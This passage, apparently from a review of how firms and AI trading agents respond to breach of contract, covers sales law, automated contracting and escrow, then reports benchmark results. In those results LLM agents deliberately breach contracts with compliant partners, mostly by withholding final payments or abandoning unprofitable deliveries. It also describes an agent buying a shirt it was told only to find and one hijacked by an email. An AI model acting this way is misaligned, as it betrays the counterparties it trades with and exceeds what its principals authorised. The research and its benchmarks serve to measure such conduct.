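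In the model, a supplier chooses how hard to work, and the value of what it delivers depends on both effort and luck. The buyer sees only the result. If the result is below a threshold, the buyer ends the relationship for good. A higher threshold makes the supplier work harder, but it also ends more relationships because of bad luck. The buyer should raise the threshold until

extra value from harder work = extra chance of a break-up × discounted value of the relationship to the buyer.

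That value is what the buyer would lose by switching to its best alternative. Suppose the relationship is worth €500,000 more than the alternative, and a stricter threshold would raise the chance of a break-up by 2 percentage points a month. The stricter threshold then costs the buyer €10,000 a month and is worthwhile only if the supplier's extra effort brings in more than that. If a new competitor reduces the existing supplier's advantage to €100,000, the cost falls to €2,000 a month, and the buyer should be stricter.

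Under the model, buyers should therefore be more tolerant in more valuable relationships and less tolerant when they have good alternatives. For the same total value, they should also be less tolerant when more of it comes from things that no contract can specify. A buyer of advertising or design work has little except the threat of leaving to make the supplier try hard, while a buyer of standard parts can rely on the contract for the basics.

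A buyer that considers only its own profit will set the threshold higher than is best for the two sides together, because it ignores the supplier's effort and what the supplier loses when trade ends. A principal that tells its agent to maximise the principal's profit would have the same problem.

The model assumes that the buyer can commit to leaving after a bad result, even if both sides would prefer to carry on. The earlier evidence on renegotiation makes this doubtful. Published scores and fixed rules may help the buyer commit, because a buyer that makes an exception for one supplier shows the others that its rules are negotiable. The model also allows only continuation or a permanent break, while the yellow light and the middle grades leave room for a warning or a smaller order.

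### Tolerance or a lack of alternatives

Firms in countries with weak courts have also tended to bargain after a breach rather than end trade. McMillan and Woodruff found this in Vietnam, Fafchamps in Ghana, and Bigsten and colleagues among African manufacturers. Together with the coffee buyers' accounts, these surveys suggest that grim trigger poorly describes what most firms do.

These studies do not show that tolerance is the better policy, because firms that answer questions about their trading partners mostly describe partners they still have. Relationships that ended after the first late delivery are less likely to appear, so firms look more forgiving on average than they were. In Kenya, relationships that lasted until the season of the violence had been worth more a year earlier than those that ended sooner. The sample of 189 contains only pairs already trading about once a week, which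 presumably had more reason than most to put up with a bad month.

Macchiavello and Morjaria point out a related weakness in surveys that observe each firm only once, such as the one McMillan and Woodruff used to study trade credit in Vietnam. Good management may explain both a firm's long relationships and its generous terms. The rose study partly avoids this problem by comparing different buyers of the same exporter, and the coffee study by comparing contracts just before and just after a price jump. But both measure sellers' behaviour better than they measure how the partners they let down respond.

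Firms may also tolerate failures because they have no other partner to turn to. Macchiavello and Morjaria report in their review that during the violence in Kenya, foreign buyers could not shift their orders to exporters in the peaceful regions or to growers in Ethiopia. In the affected regions, 83% of relationships survived, some perhaps for this reason. The coffee buyer who said that dropping a supplier was not always a good choice described a similar constraint.

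The review also covers cases in which alternatives became easier to find. In Rwanda, about 200 coffee mills bought from some 400,000 small farmers in 2012, often with loans and other services as part of the deal. Where a mill had more competitors nearby, mills and farmers relied less on such arrangements, because farmers could more easily sell to someone else and lower profits gave the mill less reason to keep its promises. An additional competitor even left farmers worse off. In Sierra Leone, the arrival of a second ice manufacturer broke up ice sellers' relationships with fishing boats, but the sellers then built new ones in which they competed by offering credit.

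In the German car industry, however, manufacturers and suppliers reported more trust where more suppliers competed for the work. One possible reason is that a manufacturer expecting to buy for many years can keep several suppliers and still give each enough future business to care about.

Trading agents will probably find new partners faster than any of these firms could. The Dutch model implies that they should then be less tolerant, although their partners would also lose less by cheating and leaving. A buyer that still wants to be tolerant could copy some of the garment buyers in the review, who pay more for otherwise identical orders in Bangladesh and stay with the same few suppliers. Other buyers choose the lowest bidder each time, and the researchers' model of the two approaches predicts that these buyers will pay less but have more failed deliveries.

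## Sales law, merchant tribunals and automated enforcement

The rose exporters and coffee mills could hardly rely on courts. Where courts work, sales law sets out what the injured side may do after a breach, and most of the responses compared so far have a legal counterpart. Suppose a supplier agrees to deliver 1,000 parts every Monday for 26 weeks at $10 each, and the buyer pays for each batch separately. In week 5, only 800 arrive.

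### A short delivery under American law

Nearly every US state has enacted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-612*, the buyer can reject the batch only if the shortage substantially impairs its value and the supplier cannot fix it. If the supplier gives adequate assurance that it will send the missing 200 parts, the buyer must accept the 800. The usual cure is a further delivery or a price reduction, according to the official comment on this section, which the D.C. Council (1963) prints with its own version. The contract's normal or known purpose also matters, so the shortage is more serious if the supplier knows that the buyer's assembly line will stop without the parts.

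If the buyer rejects a delivery, the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-508* lets the supplier replace it by the original due date. After that date, the supplier gets more time only if it had reasonable grounds to think the buyer would accept what it sent, perhaps because the buyer had accepted earlier incomplete batches at a reduced price.

Cure resembles a very mild penance. The supplier pays for a second trip and trade continues, but a supplier caught cheating loses little. Suppose each part costs $6 to make, a second trip costs $200, and the buyer notices a shortage half the time. A supplier that deliberately ships 200 parts too few saves $1,200 if the buyer doesn't notice and loses $200 if the buyer does, for an average gain of $500. Cure works well for accidents, but deterring deliberate short deliveries requires a further threat, such as the loss of future orders.

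The buyer may also have doubts about week 6. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-609* lets a party with reasonable grounds for doubt demand adequate assurance in writing and, if commercially reasonable, suspend its own performance while it waits. The buyer must still pay for the 800 parts it has accepted, but it could hold back a deposit on later batches. If the supplier doesn't give adequate assurance within a reasonable time, which can't exceed 30 days, the law treats the supplier as having repudiated the contract.

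This is a finite punishment that can end early. A two-week suspension runs its full length even after an accident, but a supplier that answers a written demand by explaining the shortage and showing that it has fixed the cause can restart trade the next day. The supplier also learns from the demand why the buyer has stopped trading.

To cancel the remaining 21 batches, the buyer must show that the failures substantially impair the value of the whole contract. A shortage of 200 parts in 26,000 would hardly do that. According to the comment, a buyer who only suspects that later batches will also fall short can demand assurance but can't cancel. However, defects add up even if the buyer accepted each one at the time. The rule is similar to the lenient versions of grim trigger that some laboratory players used, except that it depends on the damage rather than the number of breaches.

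A buyer that wants to cancel must also tell the supplier promptly. It reinstates the contract if it accepts a defective batch without giving notice of cancellation, if it sues only over past batches, or if it demands future ones. The buyer may wait for the supplier's reply to a complaint before deciding, but the supplier can ask whether the contract still stands before shipping more.

### The same delivery across a border

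The United Nations sales convention of 1980 (CISG) applies if the two firms are in different member countries, unless they exclude it. Under article 47, the buyer may give the seller a reasonable extra period, say ten days, to deliver the missing 200 parts. During that time the buyer may not use any other remedy, though it can still claim damages for the delay. If the parts have not arrived by the deadline, article 49 lets the buyer cancel the missing part of the order, however minor the breach.

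The buyer can cancel the whole batch only if the breach is fundamental. Under Article 25, a breach is fundamental if it substantially deprives the injured party of what it was entitled to expect, unless the party in breach did not foresee that result and a reasonable person in its place would not have foreseen it.

Articles 63 and 64 give a supplier the same option when a payment is late. The supplier can allow the buyer ten more days and end the contract if no money arrives. As under the lenient rules in the laboratory, the supplier punishes only after a second failure. The extension also helps when a payment confirmation has gone missing, because the buyer learns before any retaliation that the supplier thinks the payment has not arrived.

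The convention and the American code differ most over later batches. Under article 73 of the convention, the buyer may end the contract for the future if one failure gives it good grounds to conclude that a fundamental breach will follow. Under the American comment, the buyer's right to do so depends instead on the harm to the contract as a whole. Suppose the supplier's software has a fault that will cut every later batch to 300 parts, and the buyer finds out after one mild shortage. The buyer could probably end the contract at once under the convention, but would normally have to demand assurance first under the American code. The convention's test should suit agents that can inspect each other's records, since they may be able to tell a one-off error from a fault that will recur.

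The table matches the main steps with the responses they most resemble.

| Step | American code | UN convention | Closest response in a repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the supplier put it right | 2-508, 2-612 | Articles 47 and 48 | Penance, but a mild one |
| Stop until the other side reassures | 2-609 | Article 71 | Finite punishment that can end early |
| Refuse one batch | 2-612 | Article 73 | Tit-for-tat |
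| End the remaining contract | 2-612 | Articles 72 and 73 | Grim trigger with some leniency |

Article 79 of the convention makes some allowance for noise. A party owes no damages for a failure caused by an impediment beyond its control that it could not reasonably have foreseen or overcome. The party must tell its partner about the impediment, and the excuse lasts only as long as the impediment does. The partner keeps its other remedies, so a buyer may still end a contract with a blameless supplier.

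Under article 27 of the UN sales convention (CISG), a notice sent by suitable means generally counts even if it never arrives, so a supplier could lose a contract through a cancellation it never received. The two parties' agents can reduce this risk by acknowledging every notice and following up when no acknowledgement comes.

### Performing or paying damages

Damages under the convention equal the injured side's loss, including lost profit, up to what the party in breach could have foreseen when it signed. They include no extra sum as punishment. Economists of law have used this kind of rule to argue for efficient breach, the idea that a party should perform or pay damages, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a supplier has agreed to sell a batch of 1,000 parts for $10 each, another customer offers $15 each, and the buyer can replace them elsewhere for $12 each. By breaking the contract, the supplier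 earns $5,000 more and owes the buyer $2,000 for the extra cost of replacements. It keeps $3,000, the buyer is no worse off, and the parts go to the customer that will pay most for them.

The argument assumes that the buyer gets full compensation without a costly dispute, and it leaves out the value of future trade. Suppose the two sides together earn $1,000 a week more from the relationship than they would from their alternatives. At a δ of 0.9, those extra earnings from next week onwards are worth $9,000 today. If the breach has more than a one-in-three chance of ending the relationship, the expected loss exceeds the $3,000 gain. The supplier might still breach, because part of that loss falls on the buyer, and damages for one batch are unlikely to cover orders the buyer has not yet placed.

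A supplier in this position could ask to be released from that week's delivery before it breaches. Any payment between $2,000 and $5,000 for the release would leave both sides better off, and the convention lets the parties change a contract by agreement. The coffee buyers saw requests for a better price as a sign of unreliability, but a request that comes with compensation should do less harm. A principal that wants its agent to ask first would have to tell it what the relationship is worth, because an agent instructed to maximise the profit on each order would treat damages as another cost.

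### Forgiving customs and strict arbitrators

The manufacturers Macaulay studied often settled disputes as if they had no contract. The Uniform Commercial Code's drafters wanted courts to respect such habits. The code therefore defines an agreement to include the customs of the trade (usage of trade), the parties' conduct under earlier contracts (course of dealing) and their conduct under the present one (course of performance). Courts often let these override written terms.

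The National Grain and Feed Association has arbitrated disputes between American grain merchants since 1896, and its members must submit any dispute with another member to it. If a member refuses or ignores an award, the association may publish its name in the newsletter and end its membership. Bernstein, in *Merchant law in a merchant court*, found that the arbitrators, who are experts in the trade, gave far less weight to customs and past conduct than ordinary courts did, and did not let either change a written contract or the association's trade rules.

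The strictness does not come from a lack of time or knowledge. Under the trade rules, a case should take less than six months, and arbitration is fairly cheap. Bernstein (2007), in *The NGFA Arbitration System at Work*, reports that filing a $160,000 claim cost $1,600 at the NGFA, compared with $4,000 at the American Arbitration Association, which handles all kinds of commercial disputes.

Bernstein's explanation is that merchants have two sets of norms. While they expect to keep trading, they follow relationship-preserving norms, such as accepting a late delivery without complaint. Once the relationship is over, they would want a third party to apply end-game norms to any dispute. They don't necessarily want an arbitrator to decide such a dispute by the forgiving norms they followed earlier.

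An arbitrator who treats past leniency as a change to the contract could make merchants less forgiving. Suppose a contract requires delivery on Monday, but for two years the buyer has accepted deliveries up to three days late. The relationship then ends in a dispute over a late delivery that cost the buyer $50,000. If the arbitrator finds that the two had in effect changed the delivery date, the buyer loses its claim because it was patient. A buyer that foresees this will be less patient. If overlooking a late delivery earns it $500 in goodwill but adds two percentage points to the risk of losing the $50,000, its expected loss is $1,000, so it does better to complain every time.

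Under strict enforcement, a buyer risks little by forgiving a breach, because the buyer can withdraw that forgiveness and insist on the contract. Suppliers know this, which helps to deter them from taking advantage of the buyer's patience.

The evidence for this comes largely from one trade with unusual institutions. The association's trade rules already contain many of the industry's customs, and members vote on changes to them, so its arbitrators can ignore unwritten customs more safely than a court could in a trade without such a rule book. Gillette (2004) reports that defenders of the code's approach reply that Bernstein has shown, at most, that it works worse than strict interpretation under some conditions. The UN convention's approach is similar to the code's, since article 9 binds the parties to practices they have established between themselves.

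Software agents could face the same problem more often than merchants do. An agent that logs every late delivery it accepts creates a complete record of the practice that the other side can cite. It could protect itself by stating each time that it accepts the delay on this occasion only and that the contract remains unchanged.

### Whose breach it is when software fails

If the supplier's agent caused the short delivery, the Model Law on Automated Contracting offers rules for deciding who is responsible. The UN's trade law commission adopted it in July 2024, and countries may choose to enact it. Under the Model Law, the parties may agree on their own procedure for deciding whose action it was (UNCITRAL, 2025). Otherwise, the action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Leaving the work to software does not by itself excuse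 a company from a legal duty, unless another law provides otherwise. The accompanying guide treats automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality.

These provisions settle who acted but leave the consequences, including any excuse for a mistake, to ordinary contract law. They also don't cover claims against the AI provider, so a firm that has to compensate its trading partner needs another legal basis for recovering the money from that provider.

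Under an optional article, the other side may not rely on an agent's action if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Suppose a buyer's agent has ordered 1,000 parts a week for a year and suddenly orders 100,000. A supplier that starts production without checking could not count on payment. The article would not help a supplier whose agent had promised the same batch to two buyers, because neither buyer would have had any reason to suspect a mistake.

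The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can probably bind its user to a contract that no human has reviewed. Individuals may cancel such a contract if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. Companies presumably cannot use that exception, so they have more reason to set their own spending limits and confirmation steps. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v Air Canada* rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

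Finding the responsible party and proving what it authorised can be harder. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. They propose a register that ties each agent to a legal person. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, published in April 2026, lists four questions that a framework for such disputes must answer:

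- Who is ultimately behind an action?
- On whose behalf are they acting?
- What did the parties agree, and on what terms?
- What authority did the agent have, and where did it end?

Payment protocols record some of the evidence needed to resolve a dispute. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes an agent that is told to find a shirt but not to buy it, and buys it anyway. The retailer can show an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet nothing links the charge to the instruction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) helps by recording the limits that the user approved and the information that each participant saw. It does not specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records or how anyone can retrieve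 them.

Luitel proposes giving each task a unique reference number that appears in every company's records, and checking the user's limits before the money moves. American policy has not gone that far. A Senate bill from July 2026 would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but would not expressly require evidence that links different companies' systems. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed starting with agents that work inside a single organisation.

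Even a complete payment record would not settle the dispute over the 800 parts, because it cannot show how many were in the box. Two firms that trade through agents would need to file a delivery scan or a joint inspection report under the same reference number.

### Escrow and contracts that block a breach

Escrow reduces the need to choose a response to breach. A third party holds the buyer's money, pays it to the supplier on delivery and returns it otherwise. In the weekly trade, neither side could earn 5 by cheating, because the supplier isn't paid until it delivers and the buyer can't keep the parts without paying. Both would perform even in a single exchange if the service costs each side less than the 2 that side gains from the trade.

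Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply the same principle to everything an agent does under a contract. The two parties write their agreement in a formal language, with conditions that must always hold, such as a spending limit, and a goal that releases the payment when it is met. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the tools in the contract. To use a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep every condition, whatever response comes back. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one may take the agent a lot of work.

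In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. Bookings may not exceed €2,000, each hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the passport may go only to the consulate. The Airlock holds a €300 fee. The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the booking fails because the hotel has no rating yet and so no valid proof exists. The hotel then gets a 5, and requesting the rating again returns the same score. The agent also receives an email with a request to send the passport to another address, which the Airlock blocks. The agent cannot collect the fee while the visa is pending. Once it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agency receives the fee without needing the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets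 the fee back.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the conditions hold throughout for every agent, including a malicious one or one hijacked through an email. The parties have to trust the program that checks the proofs, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does, but they don't have to trust the agent or each other. The construction covers one agent under one contract, so it doesn't yet extend to a buyer and a supplier whose agents both work under the same agreement.

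Enforcement also cannot correct badly chosen terms, as Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a supply contract releases the money when the carrier records 1,000 parts by midnight on Monday. The supplier would be paid for 1,000 defective parts delivered on time, but not for 1,000 good parts delivered an hour late. Some conditions need judgement, and for these the parties can appoint an expert in advance, such as an AI model with a fixed prompt. The system then treats the expert's verdict as true, even when it is wrong. The Airlock also cannot ensure delivery. If a delivery fails, the buyer gets its money back but still has no parts and must decide whether to order from that supplier again.

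Automatic enforcement also revives the problem that Bernstein described. The grain merchants kept strict terms in reserve and forgave small failures while they traded, but an automatic contract applies the strict terms from the first week. If the parties write some tolerance into it, for instance by allowing three late deliveries in 26, the supplier knows how many it can send late without a penalty. Letting the buyer's agent waive a term case by case would avoid this, but the agent would then have to decide again how to respond to each breach.

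A deposit can support the relationship instead of replacing it. Suppose a party that cheats in the weekly trade forfeits a deposit of 1. Its gain from cheating falls from 2 to 1, and the δ needed to sustain cooperation under grim trigger falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This works only for breaches that a third party can verify. For hidden defects, escrow could make cooperation harder, because it makes trading with strangers safer, which gives a party that cheats a better alternative to the relationship.

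## AI agents performing a supply contract: the ContractSim experiments

When two agents sign a contract without escrow or a deposit, each relies on the other to perform it. Firms already use LLM agents to make such contracts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a benchmark that tests whether agents also keep the contracts they make.

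### A catering contract with hidden bad luck

In ContractSim, a customer hires a caterer for 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients, cooks and delivers in even weeks. One test contract requires two pizzas, two pastas and two soups in each of five deliveries, for a total of $180, which the customer pays in six instalments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6.

In the most uncertain versions, ingredient prices vary at random, the caterer may receive as little as half of what it orders while paying for all of it, and up to two units of each stored ingredient spoil between deliveries. Only the caterer sees any of this. After signing, the two sides cannot talk, renegotiate or give refunds, so a caterer whose tomatoes have spoiled cannot tell the customer why the soup is missing.

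The agents played against three reference players:

- The unconditional complier keeps the contract whatever its partner does.
- The exploiter never pays, or never delivers.
- The conditional complier keeps the contract until it observes a breach, and then stops for good.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both caterer and customer against itself and the other two, under 180 ready-made contracts. There were 4,860 games in total, including games between reference players. The prompts told caterers to maximise profit, and customers to maximise the money they had left plus the value of the meals. The prompts mentioned no penalty for breach and no later contracts.

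### Breaches against a partner that complied

The table compares each agent's performance with that of a conditional complier in the same role. The dollar figures are based on average earnings per contract.

| Agent | Breached first as customer | Extra earnings | Breached first as caterer | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | +$3 | 42% | +$5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | +$12 | 16% | −$8 |
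| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | +$22 | 29% | +$6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once all the meals had arrived. It broke the contract in 90% of games but still made 83% of its payments.

In the uncertain environments, agents breached about as often when a careful caterer had a 95% chance of fulfilling the contract as when it had a 55% chance, so difficult contracts do not explain these breaches. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' recorded reasoning and classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, averaged over the three models. The average for caterers was 56%, with rates ranging from 89% for Claude Opus 5 to 28% for Gemini, which breached mostly because it ran out of ingredients or cash. The customer figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain because 63 of its 162 breaches came without usable reasoning.

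Changing the contract's story and prices also affected how often Claude Opus 5 breached first. Sajja and Zimmermann retold one of the uncertain environments as a hotel-cleaning contract with prices 100 times as high, and as an AI-hosting contract with prices 1,000 times as high, but kept the underlying game the same. Averaged over both roles, Claude Opus 5 breached first in 32% of catering games, 44% of cleaning games and 57% of hosting games, while Gemini's rate stayed between 23% and 27%. A firm that tests an agent on small orders may therefore learn little about how it will handle large ones.

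### When the remaining payments no longer cover the costs

In one game, a caterer run by Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs. It then stopped delivering because it had worked out that losing those payments would cost less than performing.

The $180 contract creates the same temptation early on. By week 3 the customer has paid $130 and received one of five deliveries, so the caterer has $50 left to collect and four deliveries to make. Each delivery takes four units of mozzarella, basil and tomato, which cost about $24 at average prices even if nothing goes missing. All four would cost about $96, and at least $64 even at the lowest prices. A caterer that cares only about this contract would stop in week 4.

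Much of this temptation comes from the payment schedule. The researchers searched for contracts that would earn the two sides the most if both complied, without requiring that each side would want to continue at every step. If the customer instead paid $36 after each delivery, the caterer would have a reason to make the next one, provided it expected the customer to pay. But whichever side moves last can cheat without losing anything later, so the customer could keep the last $36.

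Sajja and Zimmermann acknowledge that a threat to stop performing cannot deter such late breaches, because little performance is left to withhold. A partner that foresaw the breach could refuse to sign, but only a large breach would make refusal worthwhile. A caterer that expects to earn $60 from the $180 contract would still sign if it knew it would lose the final $6.

In the notation of the weekly trade, δ is zero in a known last round. If both sides expect a breach in that round, neither has anything to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, leads back to a breach in the first round. People and most language models rarely follow it all the way. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, most of them older than those in ContractSim, on games that included ten-round prisoner's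 dilemmas. The three patterns below come from the cooperation games.

| Player | Cooperation before the last round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | nearly 100% at first, then declining | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% at first, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3% | below 3% |

Affonso puts the usual last-round figure for people at 10–20%. Gemini 3 Pro would be the most deceptive trading partner of the three, because its record before the last order would contain no warning. Claude's better record did not fully carry over to contracts, since the later Claude Opus 5 breached more often as the caterer than the other two models did.

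Agents that do not know when the game will end seem to cooperate more. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round of 15-round games whose length the models did not know. The models could also exchange messages, which may also have contributed to the high cooperation.

Evidence on smaller models is mixed. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model contributed its usual amount in an announced final round under all but one setting. But *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes an older model, Mixtral, that defected in the last of three rounds because there were "no future rounds to consider for reciprocity".

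A principal could use this by making contracts open-ended, or by not telling its agent that it plans to change suppliers. The partner's principal can't rely on either, so it should keep the amount at stake in the last exchange small or put the last payment in escrow.

### What instructions changed, and what they cost

Sajja and Zimmermann reran the games with one extra instruction at a time. One told the agent to avoid breaching first and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. Another told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it breached. These two instructions had the largest effects, reducing first breaches from 16–90% of games to 2.8–13.1%. A general instruction to plan ahead under uncertainty had no significant effect.

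The second instruction worked even though no further contract followed. The agents responded to a sentence about the future, which a principal can easily add. It is less clear whether they would respond as strongly to a real prospect of repeat orders if nobody mentioned it.

Compliance reduced the agents' earnings. When agents faced both the prohibition and the prospect of repeated dealing, customers' earnings fell towards those of the conditional complier, which suggests that most of their advantage had come from breach. Caterers earned much less than the conditional complier, perhaps because they bought extra ingredients to be safe.

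A principal that expects to trade again should still want its agent to comply. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol gained $22 per contract by breaching, while a compliant customer gained $144 compared with having no contract. If a breach ruled out all later contracts, then under the grim-trigger calculation, breaching would be unprofitable at any δ above about 0.13, where δ now measures how much the next contract counts relative to this one. For a patient firm, a one-in-six chance of another similar contract would be enough. This threshold is based on average gains, and a contract with an unusually large last payment would need a higher δ.

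The instruction to maximise profit from a single contract gives the agent the wrong goal for a firm with regular suppliers. The breach rates measure how often these agents breach when given that goal, and a principal that writes better instructions can expect fewer breaches. But the partner cannot see the instructions, and a principal that does not plan to trade again has a reason not to improve them.

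### Clauses for bad luck

The parties can also agree in advance what will happen after a shortage. The $180 contract has a rollover clause, which adds a shortage of up to two units of a dish to the next delivery, and a deduction clause, which lets the customer subtract the price of the missing items. Under either clause, a shortage in two consecutive deliveries is a breach. These clauses resemble two remedies that sales law allows, a second delivery and a price reduction.

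In a separate set of 162 negotiations, the agents reached 159 agreements but omitted such clauses unless a prompt suggested them. A careful caterer had a 90% chance of fulfilling the average contract. About 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal. In the harsher of the two most uncertain environments, only three of the nine model pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average.

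Negotiators prompted to consider contingency clauses added more of them, but the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil. Sajja and Zimmermann calculated that well-chosen clauses could raise both sides' earnings without making the contract less reliable, so the agents seem to have written theirs poorly.

Clauses in the ready-made contracts did not reduce the agents' breaches either. This is less surprising, since most of the customers' breaches were deliberate, and a clause about spoiled tomatoes gives a customer no reason to make the last payment.

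### What stopping for good costs an honest caterer

ContractSim's model of good conduct, the conditional complier, uses grim trigger within each contract. The scoring also favours agents that respond to a breach by breaching. A customer that overlooks one missing soup and pays on time therefore scores worse than one that stops paying.

Suppose the $180 contract has no rollover or deduction clause, and spoilage leaves the caterer one soup short in week 2. The customer values each full delivery at $70 and is due four more for $118. If the customer stops for good, it gives up $162 in net value over a soup worth $5 to it, and the caterer loses the rest of its profit.

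The loss was smaller in the actual games. The reference caterer, which tried to comply, fell short in five of 180. It earned an average of $49.80 against a customer that always paid and $49.00 against one that stopped paying at the first breach. The difference comes entirely from those five games, so the lost payments cost the caterer about $29 in each, more than half its usual profit. The customer gained about as much as the caterer lost, because the failures came late and the customer could keep the last payments. A customer in that position has a reason to treat any small shortage as a breach.

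Five failures are probably fewer than is typical, because the main games shared one random seed and the contracts for the uncertain environments had only about a 50% to 90% chance of success before any extra clauses. The games were also limited to 11 weeks, which is too short to show how the harm from never forgiving a failure grows in a longer relationship. Under the contracts that the agents negotiated, a caterer had on average a 90% chance of getting through five deliveries without a failure. At that rate, a customer who never forgives will have dropped two thirds of honest caterers after 52 deliveries.

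The tests against the exploiter raise a similar question about speed. Agents playing the customer retaliated in 89.5–100% of the games in which the caterer breached first, and those playing the caterer always retaliated when the customer breached first. But some were slow to stop performing. Against a customer that never paid, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of $19.60 as the caterer, Gemini lost $11.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. The unconditional complier lost $28.40.

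Claude's losses look like a mistake only because the customer was certain to cheat. A missed first payment could also come from an outage. If waiting costs the caterer $19.60 when the customer is cheating and saves a $49 profit when the customer is honest, waiting is the better choice on average if the chance of an honest delay exceeds about 29%. ContractSim has no honest customers who pay late, so it cannot reward an agent for judging this chance well.

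Quick retaliation also does not prevent the initial loss. A conditionally compliant customer dealing with a caterer who never delivered lost an average of $56 of its $200 budget, because it had to pay before the first delivery. A smaller first instalment would have protected the customer better than any response to the breach.

### Contracts that agents write for themselves: CT-Bench

ContractSim leaves enforcement to the two parties. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can write contracts that someone else enforces. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left if it reaches the goal,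 and nothing otherwise.

Without a contract, a player can promise to pay for some of its partner's later steps but refuse when the time comes. Six older models, each told to be selfish, played copies of themselves on 80 boards. They broke 32% of these promises on average, and the rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. These figures include promises that a player no longer had the chips to keep.

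Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game. The first listed the squares each player would pay for, and a program transferred the chips automatically. The second stated the same kind of deal in plain language, and an AI judge decided at each move whether the contract applied. In the third, players promised each other some of the points they would get for reaching the goal.

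| Contract | Both players reached the goal | Promises outside the contract broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 32% |
| List of squares | 79% | 29% |
| Plain language | 57% | 33% |
| Share of points | 62% | 30% |

The agents were about as unreliable as before when a promise lay outside the contract. The list of squares helped because it replaced many of those promises with automatic transfers. It helped most when an honest model met a dishonest one. On boards where each player needed the other, GPT-4.1 averaged 3 points without the list when Qwen-3-30B moved first, because Qwen kept only 6 of its 102 promises. With the list, GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5 points when Qwen moved first and 54 when GPT-4.1 did.

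Plain-language contracts did worst. Bad rulings were not the cause, since the judge made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to trade. Players with plain-language contracts often refused to trade, and they cited the contract in 94% of refusals, compared with 74% for players with lists. An agent can thus rely on a contract for help that the contract does not provide.

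CT-Bench has a problem similar to the unpaid last instalment. On some boards, one player controls the squares next to the goal and no longer needs its partner once its own route is secure. Without a contract, these players broke 30% of their promises at those squares, compared with 21% when they were due some of the points their partner would earn for finishing. ContractSim's customers had no such stake in the caterer's success and nothing to gain from paying once the last meal had arrived.

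## Language models in long repeated games: memory, retaliation and forgiveness

ContractSim's short contracts gave the agents little time to quarrel and reconcile. Researchers have also had language models play repeated games, some up to 500 rounds long. These games show more about how the models retaliate and what makes them forgive.

### Early models and their opponents

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3. But defecting was also the more profitable reply, because the program went on cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, so the test could not show whether GPT-4 was unforgiving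 or exploitative.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found more forgiving models in 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 readily forgave opponents that defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 behaved more like grim trigger and cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated. These opponents ignored what the model did, so retaliation could not improve their behaviour.

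Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within about ten rounds. Oddly, when given the whole history, it then drifted back and was cooperating fully after round 50, whereas it kept defecting when given only the last ten rounds.

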